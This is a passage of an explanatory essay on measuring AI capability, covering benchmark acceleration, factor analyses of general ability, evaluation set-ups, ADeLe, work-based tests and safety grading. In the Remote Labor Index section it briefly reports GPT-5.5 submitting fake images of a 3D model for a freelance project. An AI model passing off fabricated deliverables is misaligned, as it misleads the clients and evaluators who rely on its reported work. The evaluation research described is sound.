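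The fourth measure, based on a coding benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not trained their models for these conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

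If the best score keeps rising, an order-preserving rescaling can always turn the rise into a straight line, so any claim about acceleration depends on the choice of scale. The claim would be safer if reasoning models and other models had crossed the same part of the scale at different speeds, because a rescaling would affect both equally. But their score ranges hardly overlap. In figures that Epoch AI compiled in September 2026, the best models without reasoning rose from 126.2 to 137.6 at 6 points a year, and the best reasoning models rose from 136.6 to 162.5 at 14 points a year. Counting each point above 137 as three sevenths of a point would make the two speeds equal.

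That scale would be arbitrary unless someone had a reason to compress scores above 137. The acceleration still appears on the scales that people actually use, including the index and the logarithm of time horizons, and Lewis also finds it in the simple percentage of METR's tasks that models complete. The claim that Opus 4.6 added more than all earlier progress combined holds only when time horizons are measured in minutes.

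Lewis offers a reason to doubt the upper part of the scale. From 2024 onwards, benchmark designers produced many new tests, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the skills reasoning models are best at. Adding these tests may have made the index favour the new models, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is a change in what the index measures.

If so, the newer benchmarks should separate models more sharply than the older ones, which fits the steeper slopes that Lewis found. Without the penalty that Epoch's original method used to restrain extreme values, the newer slopes are about twice as steep as the older ones. Lewis thinks that Epoch's other measures roughly fit this account too:

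- WeirdML is a single benchmark with a shallow slope, so a change in the mix of benchmarks could not affect it, and it shows no acceleration.
- The mathematics index has one component from before 2024, MATH Level 5, with a slope 30–40% lower than the others. The index accelerates, but apparently less than Epoch's general index does. (Lewis admits to possibly seeing what he hopes to see.)
- METR's task set joins very short software tasks, which make up about a quarter of the total, to longer ones. Progress speeds up at roughly the point where models have mastered the short tasks and moved on to the longer ones.

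Longer tasks should separate models more sharply because they require a model to get many steps right. If a model's success rate on a single step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on ten steps rises from 35% to 60%. Steady improvement on single steps would then look like a sudden acceleration where the long tasks begin.

A model's METR time horizon can fall when the model succeeds at more tasks, which supports the idea that METR's two kinds of task do not fit on one curve. For example, changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its 50% time horizon by about 25%. METR fits a single slope to all of a model's results, and failures on short tasks make the curve flatter. With those failures changed to successes, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

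Lewis admits several weaknesses in the analysis. He chose the start of 2024 as a dividing line, looked up some release dates himself, and did not refit the index to older and newer benchmarks separately. Older benchmarks may also look less sharp only because most models in the data are recent and score near the maximum on them.

Steeper slopes alone can't explain the acceleration, because Epoch's equation allows for them. Lewis's account works only if the benchmarks also differ in a way the equation doesn't allow for, either in the shape of their curves or in the skills they test. Epoch's mathematics index weakens the case a little, because it estimates a separate slope for every question and still shows an acceleration. But it covers only mathematics, so it can't show whether the general index has shifted towards the skills of reasoning models.

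The two sides disagree less than the argument over slopes suggests. Epoch warns that the three measures that show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. The evidence for faster progress is good for checkable tasks but much weaker for general capability. Better evidence would come from benchmarks outside those two fields that keep the same questions throughout and range widely enough in difficulty to score models from both before and after 2024. Epoch says a shortage of benchmarks covering enough generations of models limits its analysis.

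## Is there one property, and does it belong to the model

A claim about how fast general capability is growing assumes general capability is one thing. If it is several things, each may have sped up by a different amount, and an index can only combine those changes. The claim also assumes the capability belongs to the model, although the same model can score very differently depending on the tools, instructions and computing time evaluators give it.

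### How many abilities lie behind a set of scores

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that they differed in a single general ability. Researchers use factor analysis to test proposals like this. Suppose that one ability, or factor, affects three tests, and that scores on the tests correlate with it at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Statisticians call these correlations loadings. If nothing else connects the tests, the correlation between any two of them should be the product of their loadings, which gives 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. Researchers know only the correlations between tests, so they estimate the loadings from those. If one factor cannot reproduce the correlations, they add a second.

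Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in a test's scores that the factor accounts for. Here the shares are 81%, 64% and 49%, so the factor explains 65% on average. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation, then a second sum uncorrelated with the first.

The first studies of language models disagreed. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three partly correlated factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and skill at predicting the next word. Their statistical model fitted poorly, as they had expected with only 29 language models. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) studied 591 models and found a general factor that explained 66% of the variation, compared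 with 40–50% in people. They had expected four narrower abilities beneath it, as in theories of human intelligence. That structure failed, and a single factor alone also fitted badly, so they settled on a general factor plus a smaller one for knowledge and reading.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham analysed the data behind Epoch's index. The first component captured about half of the variation. The second, which was only borderline significant, gave positive weights to tests of office work and computer use and negative weights to video and very hard mathematics. Burnham could not name this second component until a colleague looked at the results and said "it's Claude". Anthropic's models took the top five places on it. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* reported that recent Claude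 models still had the software advantage but that the gap in mathematics might be narrowing.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared how well six possible structures fitted the results on a public leaderboard of open models. They preferred a "bifactor" structure, in which success on each question depends on a general ability and a second ability specific to that benchmark. But under every structure, some questions were more closely related than predicted. The more flexible structures also fitted well after the researchers shuffled the questions among the benchmarks at random, so a benchmark's name is an incomplete guide to what its questions have in common.

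Even a single benchmark may measure more than one ability. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) modeled one ability for MMLU's science and technology subjects and another for the rest. The two abilities were nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.965, but modeling them separately still predicted held-out answers better than modeling them as one.

The table adds three studies. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used results from Artificial Analysis. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) studied how the general factor changes over time. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* tested whether that factor is a proxy for model size.

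| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | Factor analysis | Three factors, 82% of variation together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests | Factor analysis | General factor, 66%, and a smaller one for knowledge and reading |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | Principal components | One component with about half, and a borderline second |
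| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | Principal components | One component, 90%, or 77% without the trend over time |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | Factor analysis | One factor, 75% |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6 benchmarks | Factor analysis, six structures compared | General factor plus one for each benchmark |
| *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* | 4,395 | 19 tasks from one benchmark | Factor analysis | One factor with 72% of shared variation, or three with 41%, 36% and 14% |

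### Why the studies disagree

*One Capability or Many?* notes that the number of factors researchers find depends on their rule for when to stop adding them as much as on the data. Krakauer encountered this problem with six benchmarks and nine models. One common rule, which keeps any factor that accounts for more variation than a single test does, would have kept a second factor. A stricter rule, which compares each factor with those that appear in randomly shuffled scores, rejected it.

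The first component's share also depends on which models are included. Among schoolchildren of all ages, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age, but the correlation nearly vanishes within a single year group. Newer AI models are likewise better than older ones at most things, which makes scores on different benchmarks rise together. When Krakauer subtracted each benchmark's trend over time, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so general improvement accounted for some of the factor but not all of it. Krakauer also found a share of 92% among models from the year to March 2024 and 77% among models from the following six months, and took this as a sign that companies had begun to specialise. With only seven models in each group, the difference may well be due to chance.

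The ADeLe Team (2026), who propose a different way of profiling models, point out that factor analysis cannot detect an ability that all the models share. For example, every leading model can write grammatical English, so grammar explains none of the differences between them and will not show up as a factor, even though almost every test requires it. Factor analysis also misses any ability that every model lacks. This matters less for people, because their abilities are relatively stable, whereas AI developers replace the whole population of models every year or two.

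The choice of tests also limits what a study can find. Ilić and Gignac had no tests of spatial ability and concede that this narrow range may have strengthened their general factor. The ADeLe Team similarly criticize Burnham's data, which came mostly from tests of reasoning and mathematics. But the general factor does not disappear when the range is wider. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones.

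### Whether the general factor is just size

Ryan Kearns argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the general factor is largely a stand-in for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. An ordinary factor analysis of his 19 tasks, which range from spotting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects, produced a dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variation. Parameter count accounted for 47% of the differences between models on that factor. The methods psychologists developed for people don't account for parameter count, because people have no equivalent.

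Kearns proposes an alternative, the structured capabilities model, in which size influences several capabilities and those capabilities influence the scores, allowing for measurement error. Kearns also converted the scores to log-odds and then found three smaller factors instead of the dominant one. Kearns concluded that the dominant factor had been an illusion created by size.

His results suggest, however, that converting to log-odds broke up the general factor and that allowing for size made little difference. A version that used log-odds but ignored size had almost the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variation. Converting to log-odds doesn't change how the models rank on any task. So the number of large factors, like the size of a gap between two models, can depend on how a scale is spaced.

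Size also explains too little. After Kearns removed its effect, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. He then predicted how the best-scoring models would do on tasks left out of the analysis. The average squared error was 3.56 using size alone, 1.47 using principal components and 1.16 using the structured capabilities model, though the difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Most of the predictive power therefore came from something other than parameter count.

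Even a perfect correlation would not show that the factor measures size, just as benchmark scores correlate with release dates without measuring them. Size may be one of the things that make a model capable, but it does not improve every ability. Hardy and colleagues found that the general factor rose reliably with size, while the ability specific to an instruction-following test did not and depended on how developers had tuned the model.

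### A common factor without a common cause

Krakauer distinguishes between a general factor as a statistical pattern and a general factor as a cause. Studies of AI models have established the pattern, but several different causes could produce it. Thomson described one in 1916, as an alternative to Spearman's general ability. Suppose that models have 100 unrelated skills, and that each test draws equally on 80 of them picked at random. Two tests will share about 64 skills, and their scores will correlate at about 0.8, close to the average of 0.82 that Krakauer found among eight AI benchmarks. A factor analysis of Thomson's tests would show a strong general factor, even though the models would have only separate skills.

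How AI companies spend their money could also produce the pattern. Burnham imagines two worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and they work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but a model should get better at tasks nobody trained it for only in the deep one.

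Burnham treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic worked hard on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. A better test would be whether performance on an unusual task follows the general component. But people outside the companies don't know what the training data contained, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for a model.

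Evidence from tuning also counts against a single ability. In Burnell and colleagues' data, models tuned to follow instructions tended to do better on the reasoning factor and worse on next-word prediction. Hardy and colleagues found that some tuning associated with better instruction-following was also associated with lower scores on the ability specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. If all these skills depended on one ability, improving one should not make another worse. However, both studies compared different models instead of running an experiment in which the same model was tuned in different ways.

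Another of Krakauer's arguments for trade-offs is much weaker. After he removed the first component from five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between the remaining scores were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. He reads this as evidence that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But the five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the component, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, with positive scores on some benchmarks offset by negative scores on others. With five benchmarks, this alone forces the average correlation to about −0.25, whether or not any trade-off exists. The correlations that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with difficult science questions, and school arithmetic with coding.

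A realist who says that the index measures one quantity therefore needs evidence from changing models, and very little exists. A conventionalist can treat the number of abilities as a choice of description. The ADeLe Team's method starts with such a choice: experts define 18 capabilities in advance, and a language model rates how much of each a question requires. The team then check how well these ratings predict which questions a model will get right, and they report that this check matters more than the initial list. This is close to the coherentist view, because the list starts as a convention but has to be justified by how well it predicts results.

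### The model and its set-up

Even if there were a single ability, it would be unclear whether it belonged to the model, because evaluators never test a model alone. They give it instructions, a limit on computation and often a scaffold, which is software that connects the model to tools such as a web browser.

The computation limit can affect a score more than the choice of model does. On the Artificial Analysis index, switching Claude Opus 5.5 from maximum to low effort lowers its score by 23 points, more than three times the gap between it and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 when both use maximum effort. Kearns also cites several studies in which paraphrasing questions, or changing the names in arithmetic problems, shifted models' scores sharply.

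Contamination, where a model's training data includes test questions, raises a different problem. Suppose a model can solve half of all problems of a certain kind and has memorised the answers to a fifth of the problems on a test. It will score 60%, with 20 points from memory and 40 from solving half of the rest. The memorised answers are stored in the model, but the ten points above 50% depend on both the model and the test, and they would disappear on a test with new questions.

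Differences in set-up also affect Epoch's index. Epoch ran some of the benchmarks itself in a consistent way, but it took other results from outside sources, including those for MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Ho and colleagues say that these outside results generally do not use the same scaffold for every model. Part of the gap between two models on the index could therefore come from their scaffolds, and the margins of error would not reflect this if one company's models usually had better scaffolds.

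Researchers disagree on what counts as one model. Ho and colleagues list o3 at its high setting, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 64,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning. Burnham merges all of a model's settings and keeps its best score on each benchmark. Both choices are reasonable, but Ho and colleagues describe a model as someone might run it on a particular occasion, while Burnham describes the best it can do.

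Hardy and colleagues found that who submitted a model to the leaderboard accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores, more than the model's architecture and type of tuning combined. After they adjusted for such influences, only one of the models in the top 1% stayed there, although about 90% of those in the top 10% stayed in the top 10%. They think the submitter's influence reflects training data, computing power and tuning methods, so they don't regard it as random error. It should be removed when comparing architectures but left in when choosing a model to use, since good training data improves the model no matter who deserves the credit.

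Krakauer thinks it makes little sense to test today's models without tools. He compares it to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write anything down, and he concludes that intelligence belongs to the individual and the tools together. His argument is persuasive about usefulness, because an employer who wants financial reports has no reason to care how well a model does arithmetic without a calculator.

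If evaluators put two models in the same scaffold, with the same tools and budget, any reliable difference in their results must come from the models. But which model does better may depend on the set-up. Suppose model A solves 60% of a set of tasks without tools and model B solves 50%, but with tools A solves 65% and B solves 75%. Evaluators cannot find out which is better "in itself" by removing the set-up, because a model with no instructions and no computing time does nothing.

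### Compared with whom

Some scores also depend on the people whom models are compared with. METR's time horizon would fall if METR hired faster workers, because each task would count as shorter even though the models' results would be the same. Claims that a model has reached "human level" have the same problem, since the humans are often whichever students or paid volunteers the researchers could find.

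In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero and colleagues propose using the whole world population as the reference group. They define the level of a question as

*L* = −log*_B_*(*p*)

where *p* is the share of the world's people who would answer it correctly and *B* is the base of the logarithm. With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2. The reference group makes a large difference. If half of a group of graduates can answer a question but only 5% of the world can, its level is 0.3 by the first standard and 1.3 by the second.

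Nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues start from published results of school assessments and reasoning tests, then ask a language model to estimate the worldwide success rate from the sample's rate and a description of who was in it. The estimate has to account for factors such as age, access to schooling and how much people forget after leaving school. The researchers checked the method by predicting a whole sample's results from those of a subgroup, and the best version made small errors. This check cannot show that the estimates are right for people who took none of the tests. The researchers also calibrate *B* separately for each of the ADeLe Team's 18 dimensions, to make levels comparable across dimensions. On the resulting scales, current AI models are stronger in knowledge than in other abilities, relative to people.

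Romero and colleagues compare their approach to James Watt's use of horsepower, which expressed the power of very different machines in one familiar unit. But Watt used horses only to set the size of the unit. An engine with twice the horsepower does twice the work per second, however strong horses are. On the population scale, people's performance also determines which questions count as harder and which steps count as equal. If schooling improved worldwide, questions would move down the scale by different amounts, and a model's level could fall without any change in the model. Evaluators could prevent this by fixing the reference population as of a certain date, but the spacing would still describe how rare an ability is among people rather than how much more a question demands of a model.

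### Why a relational property can still be real

Many real properties depend on something outside the object, as a realist can point out to a conventionalist who takes capability's dependence on tools, effort and people as a sign that it is a matter of agreement. An astronaut with a mass of 70 kilograms weighs about 687 newtons on Earth and 113 on the Moon. Nobody decides either weight by agreement, and a faulty set of scales on the Moon gives a wrong answer. Similarly, it is a fact that a model with certain tools and a certain budget succeeds on a certain share of tasks, even if no one has tried it. A model's level on the population scale is also a fact, though it can change when the population does, just as the tallest person in a room may no longer be the tallest when somebody else walks in.

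Evaluators' standard set-up is a convention, like the standard value for gravity. Choosing one set-up as the standard doesn't change what a model can do in the others.

Physicists can work out an object's weight anywhere from its mass and the local gravity, and the heavier of two objects on Earth is also the heavier on the Moon. Evaluators do not know whether models have a property that corresponds to mass. They could investigate by running the same models in many set-ups. If each set-up shifted all the models' log-odds equally, one number for each model would be enough, and the set-up would act like local gravity. If models changed rank between set-ups, as A and B do in the invented example, no rescaling could undo the reversal. Each model would still have real capabilities, but evaluators would have to report them separately for each set-up, as the dispositional account already requires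 for each kind of task.

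## Do different measures agree, and do they predict anything

If several tests detect the same general capability, measures built in different ways should agree about it and predict how a model will do on tasks it hasn't tried yet. Realists treat agreement between such measures as evidence of a common property, as when different methods gave similar values for the Avogadro constant. Epoch's index and METR's time horizon agree closely, but they have more in common than those methods did.

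### The index and the time horizon

Ho and colleagues took the models that had both a capability score and a time horizon and picked about 60% of them at random. They fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon, and kept the other 40% to check it. With the horizon in minutes, the line becomes

horizon = exp(3.69 × *C* − 4.58)

where *C* is capability on the paper's scale. The fit had an R² of 0.85, meaning that capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. One unit of capability multiplies the horizon by about 40. Five points on the public index are about 0.21 units, which multiplies it by 2.2, in line with Epoch's rule that five points go with a doubling.

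| Model | Capability | Horizon from the formula | METR's original estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 92 minutes |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 137 minutes |

The formula also predicts the horizons of later models reasonably well. Converting the index scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to the paper's scale gives horizons of about 3 and 6.5 hours, while METR measured 4.9 and 12 hours. Both predictions are too short, partly because METR's estimates for recent models got longer when it enlarged its task set. But the predicted increase from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 is 2.2-fold, close to the measured 2.5-fold.

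Most single benchmarks predicted horizons less well. GPQA Diamond had an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², so its predictions were worse than guessing the average horizon for every model. This is odd because SWE-bench Verified tests coding and METR's tasks are mostly software.

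In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis doubts that the agreement counts as independent evidence. METR and Epoch use the same S-shaped curve. METR also gives every model the same tasks, so the number a model completes almost determines its horizon. The logarithm of the horizon therefore behaves much like another benchmark score, and benchmark scores tend to rise together anyway. The two measures cover many of the same models and lean towards similar tasks, so they may share a distortion, as in Lewis's explanation of the 2024 acceleration.

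Lewis concedes that METR timed people separately from the models. Models' success did not have to fall steadily with the logarithm of those times, so the good fit of METR's curve is an empirical finding rather than true by definition.

The correlation is also weak evidence that the index's steps are equal. Newer models do better on both measures, which would produce a high correlation even if the measures had little else in common. The index tracks a plain ranking of the models so closely that a straight-line fit hardly tests whether the steps are equal. Perrin and Millikan got similar values for the same constant, but Ho and colleagues had to fit two numbers to convert one measure into the other.

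An independent check would use different tasks, human judges and no S-shaped curve. It would compare models of the same age, so that general progress could not explain any agreement, and the evaluators would publish their predictions first. Field experiments on how much faster people work with a model could supply the evidence. Lewis notes that as time horizons rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, METR's studies of software engineers found effects ranging from a 20% loss of speed to a 20% gain, with many caveats. The two measures agree poorly, though productivity also depends on tools and working habits, and engineers may have used the early gains to make their work easier.

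### Predicting which questions a model will get right

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses ADeLe, the method that starts from 18 capabilities defined in advance, to try to predict which test questions a model will get wrong. Knowing only that the model averages 80% on the test doesn't help with this. *Nature* published a version of the paper in 2026.

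ADeLe rates each question by how much of each capability it demands. Eleven of the 18 scales cover cognitive abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need for it. (A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess, which is 75% for a question with four options.)

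In one well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne then moves it to a box. A child has to say where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

A rubric for each scale describes levels from 0 to "5 or above", with three example questions per level. OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing almost 290,000 ratings. Five people rated a sample of the questions and then agreed on consensus ratings, which had an average correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4o's.

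To find a model's level on one scale, such as knowledge of natural science, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions on which no other demand rates higher than science. Otherwise a model might fail a science question because of the mathematics in it. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level and take the level where the curve crosses 50%. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 4.3.

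A level is less sensitive than an average to the mix of questions. Llama answered 62% of the selected science questions correctly. If a designer repeated the level-5 questions 500 times, Llama's average would fall below 40%, but its success rate at level 5 would not change and its level would still be 4.3. The mix also explains some conflicting claims about whether AI can reason. According to the ADeLe Team, the same model can score above 90% on an undemanding reasoning test and below 15% on a demanding one.

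In a separate step, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. They did this for each of 15 models, using the ratings of each question and whether the model had answered it correctly. They measured the program's accuracy by AUROC, the probability that it gave a higher chance of success to a random question the model got right than to a random question it got wrong. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

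| Questions to predict | Average AUROC | Average error in the predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| Questions from unseen tasks | 0.81 | 2 percentage points |
| Questions from unseen benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 percentage points |

A language model trained on the text of the questions predicted results as well as the demand ratings did on familiar tasks (0.84) but slightly worse on unseen tasks (0.79), and its accuracy fell sharply on unseen benchmarks. Predictions based on demand ratings therefore carry over to new material better than those based on wording. They still lose accuracy, especially for reasoning models, where AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 on unseen benchmarks.

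The ADeLe Team's summary gives an accuracy of about 88% for predictions about GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. In the 2025 paper, 0.88 is GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, which is not the percentage of correct predictions.

### What stays conventional in ADeLe

Like Voudouris and colleagues, the ADeLe Team object to scales on which adding new models can change the scores of old ones, as can happen on Epoch's index. ADeLe calculates each model's level from that model's answers alone, so testing another model cannot change it.

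The levels depend on the rubrics and on GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues accept that the ratings have no "ground truth" and that human raters are not a gold standard either. If a newer language model rated the same questions more strictly, every tested model would get a different level without having changed. GPT-4o's role is like that of the standard observer in the definition of the lumen.

The 50% threshold is another convention, and so is part of the curve. Zhou and colleagues assume that every model would fail at demand level 20 and give this assumption half the weight in the fit, although the ratings stop at 5. The assumption matters most for strong models, which still answer many level-5 questions correctly. Their levels can exceed 5, so they depend partly on assumed performance on questions harder than any in the test.

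Zhou and colleagues describe the levels as a ratio scale, on which level 4 would be twice level 2. The random forest's accuracy is good evidence that the rubrics put questions in a useful order, but not that the levels are evenly spaced, as a ratio scale requires. A decision tree uses only whether a rating falls above or below a cut-off, so renumbering the levels 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 would leave the predictions the same.

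### Equal scores and unequal work

Epoch AI also tests models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judges the results as it would judge an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with the same average, 65%. The index also put them close together, at 164 and 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

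The next pair of models did not fit the pattern. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the index in November, but Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's work, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Under the index's equation, that 17-point gap would require a lead of about 4 index points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, or about 11 on one as shallow as WeirdML. Uncertainty in the index could account for a 4-point lead but is unlikely to account for 11. None of the six models in the study met the employee standard on any task.

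On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks often leave out work that is hard to grade, and judging which findings matter is an example.

The two models ranked in the opposite order on another test of professional work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from fields including chip design, law and finance. They chose fields where they expect the best models to matter most, and rejected the usual method of choosing them by share of the economy. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, though it did badly at software engineering.

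Both results are compatible with a tie on the index, since two models can have the same overall score while each is better at different work. But an employer choosing between them then learns little from the tie. In this respect, the index is more like a consumer price index than an estimate of a physical constant.

The Remote Labor Index uses complete jobs instead of test questions. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. Human judges compare each AI submission with a professional's work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best AI agent completed 2.5% of the projects to that standard in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 completed 16.1% in July 2026. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

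These three recent models rank in the same order on Epoch's index, so the index has some predictive value here. The two measures may not be independent, though, because the index already includes a benchmark of paid freelance projects. In July, Fable 5 also had a larger budget than the other models, up to $150 per project compared with up to $50.

Time horizons measured on software tasks were a much worse guide to freelance work in general. The typical freelance project took a professional 11.5 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, but it completed only about 4% of the projects. 新智元 also reports that projects that took people longer were harder for AI in programming, but not in general.

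The Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with Scale AI, also tried replacing the human judges with AI ones. The AI judges put the models in roughly the right order but overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate by a factor of almost 3 and Opus 4.8's by a factor of about 2.5. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, and a judge could tell they were fake only by opening the 3D model.

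### Rankings that hold while scores fall

The AI judges' ranking was more reliable than their scores. In a 2026 workshop paper, *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, Paul expects this to be common. Repeatable results are enough to support a ranking, but not a claim about capability, which needs evidence from beyond the benchmark. Paul predicts that rewording a test's questions will preserve the ranking, while changing the structure of the tasks will make scores collapse.

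Paul compared rankings across 264,761 reworded questions and found a rank correlation, Kendall's tau, above 0.9. If no models tied, more than 95% of pairs of models stayed in the same order. Changing a benchmark's structure affected scores more than rewording its questions did. Scores fell from 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified to 77.8% on its successor, SWE-bench Pro, though the ranking held. They fell from 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, to 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3, which puts models in unfamiliar interactive games.

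A model may score lower on a new test only because the test is harder. Epoch's equation would attribute much of the drop to difficulty, so the model's estimated capability need not fall. But anyone who took 84.6% on the older test as proof of a general ability to solve unfamiliar puzzles would have expected more than 0.37% on the newer one.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, so the collapse did not reveal a lasting limit. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says the model is better at exploring unfamiliar environments and at learning how to explore them. That suggests a real gain in ability, but only another change in the test's structure could show how far the gain extends.

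Models with the same perfect score can still differ. Paul found two models that both scored 100% on a test, although one was about 40 times as sensitive to rewording as the other.

### What a finite test can certify

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) examines when evaluators can infer a capability from a limited number of tests. It defines a capability relative to a family of tasks, such as every possible addition problem. Evaluators choose the family, but how the model performs across it is a matter of fact.

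Average performance is the easier case. Suppose one employer's work is 80% coding and 20% law, and another's is the reverse. A test with equal numbers of coding and law questions can serve both if the evaluator weights each coding question 1.6 and each law question 0.4 for the first employer, and swaps the weights for the second.

Wu and colleagues prove that an evaluator can estimate a model's average performance for *m* employers at once with a number of questions proportional to

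(1 + *V*) × log(*m*/δ) / ε²

Here ε is the largest acceptable error and δ is the acceptable risk of exceeding it. *V* measures how poorly one shared test covers everyone's work. Each employer has an average of (weight − 1)² over the questions in the test, and *V* is the largest of these averages when the test is chosen to make that largest average as small as possible. In the example, *V* is 0.36. For ten employers whose work had nothing in common, it would be 9, and a shared test would save nothing.

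This result holds for any model, regardless of how it works internally, but the evaluator has to know which tasks each employer has and how often they come up. The test must also include every kind of task that matters. METR's software tasks include no animation, so no weighting of them could estimate success at it.

Certifying that a model follows a rule without exception is much harder. For example, there are about 1.1 trillion possible sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 1,048,575. Suppose one program gets them all right and another gets 1,001 wrong, all in one block at an unknown place in the list. By Wu and colleagues' argument, an evaluator who tries 274 million sums has at most a one-in-four chance of hitting the block. If the evaluator misses it, the two programs give identical results. Choosing each sum based on earlier answers does not help, because every answer is correct until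 the evaluator hits the block.

Such a fault affects about one in a billion sums of randomly chosen numbers, so it hardly matters unless an error would have very serious consequences or someone is looking for a sum that fails.

Knowing something about how a program works can make certification possible. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which check whether the number of 1s in certain positions of a string of 0s and 1s is odd or even. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all strings. If an evaluator knows that a program computes some parity function, the wrong one has only about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 random tests. The addition example has no such guarantee, because a program that gets the tested sums right could still do anything on the others. To certify by testing that a language model follows a rule, evaluators would need similar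 knowledge about the model, such as that it uses one procedure for every sum.

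## Safety scores and agreed limits on capability

One wrong sum in a billion hardly matters unless somebody is looking for it, but safety testers have to allow for people who search for the one request that will get a model to help with a crime. Testers also have to separate what a model is able to do from its propensities, meaning what it tends to do when it has the choice.

### Grades relative to other models

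MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks, released version 1.0 of its AILuminate benchmark in December 2024. It covers 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, weapons of mass destruction, suicide, hate, defamation and bad advice about health or money. Testers send the model about 12,000 prompts that MLCommons keeps secret. A group of language models trained for the job then judges whether each response violates a written standard. The share of violating responses determines the grade:

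| Grade | Share of responses that violate the standard |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference share |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times the reference share |
| Fair | Between 1.5 and 3 times the reference share |
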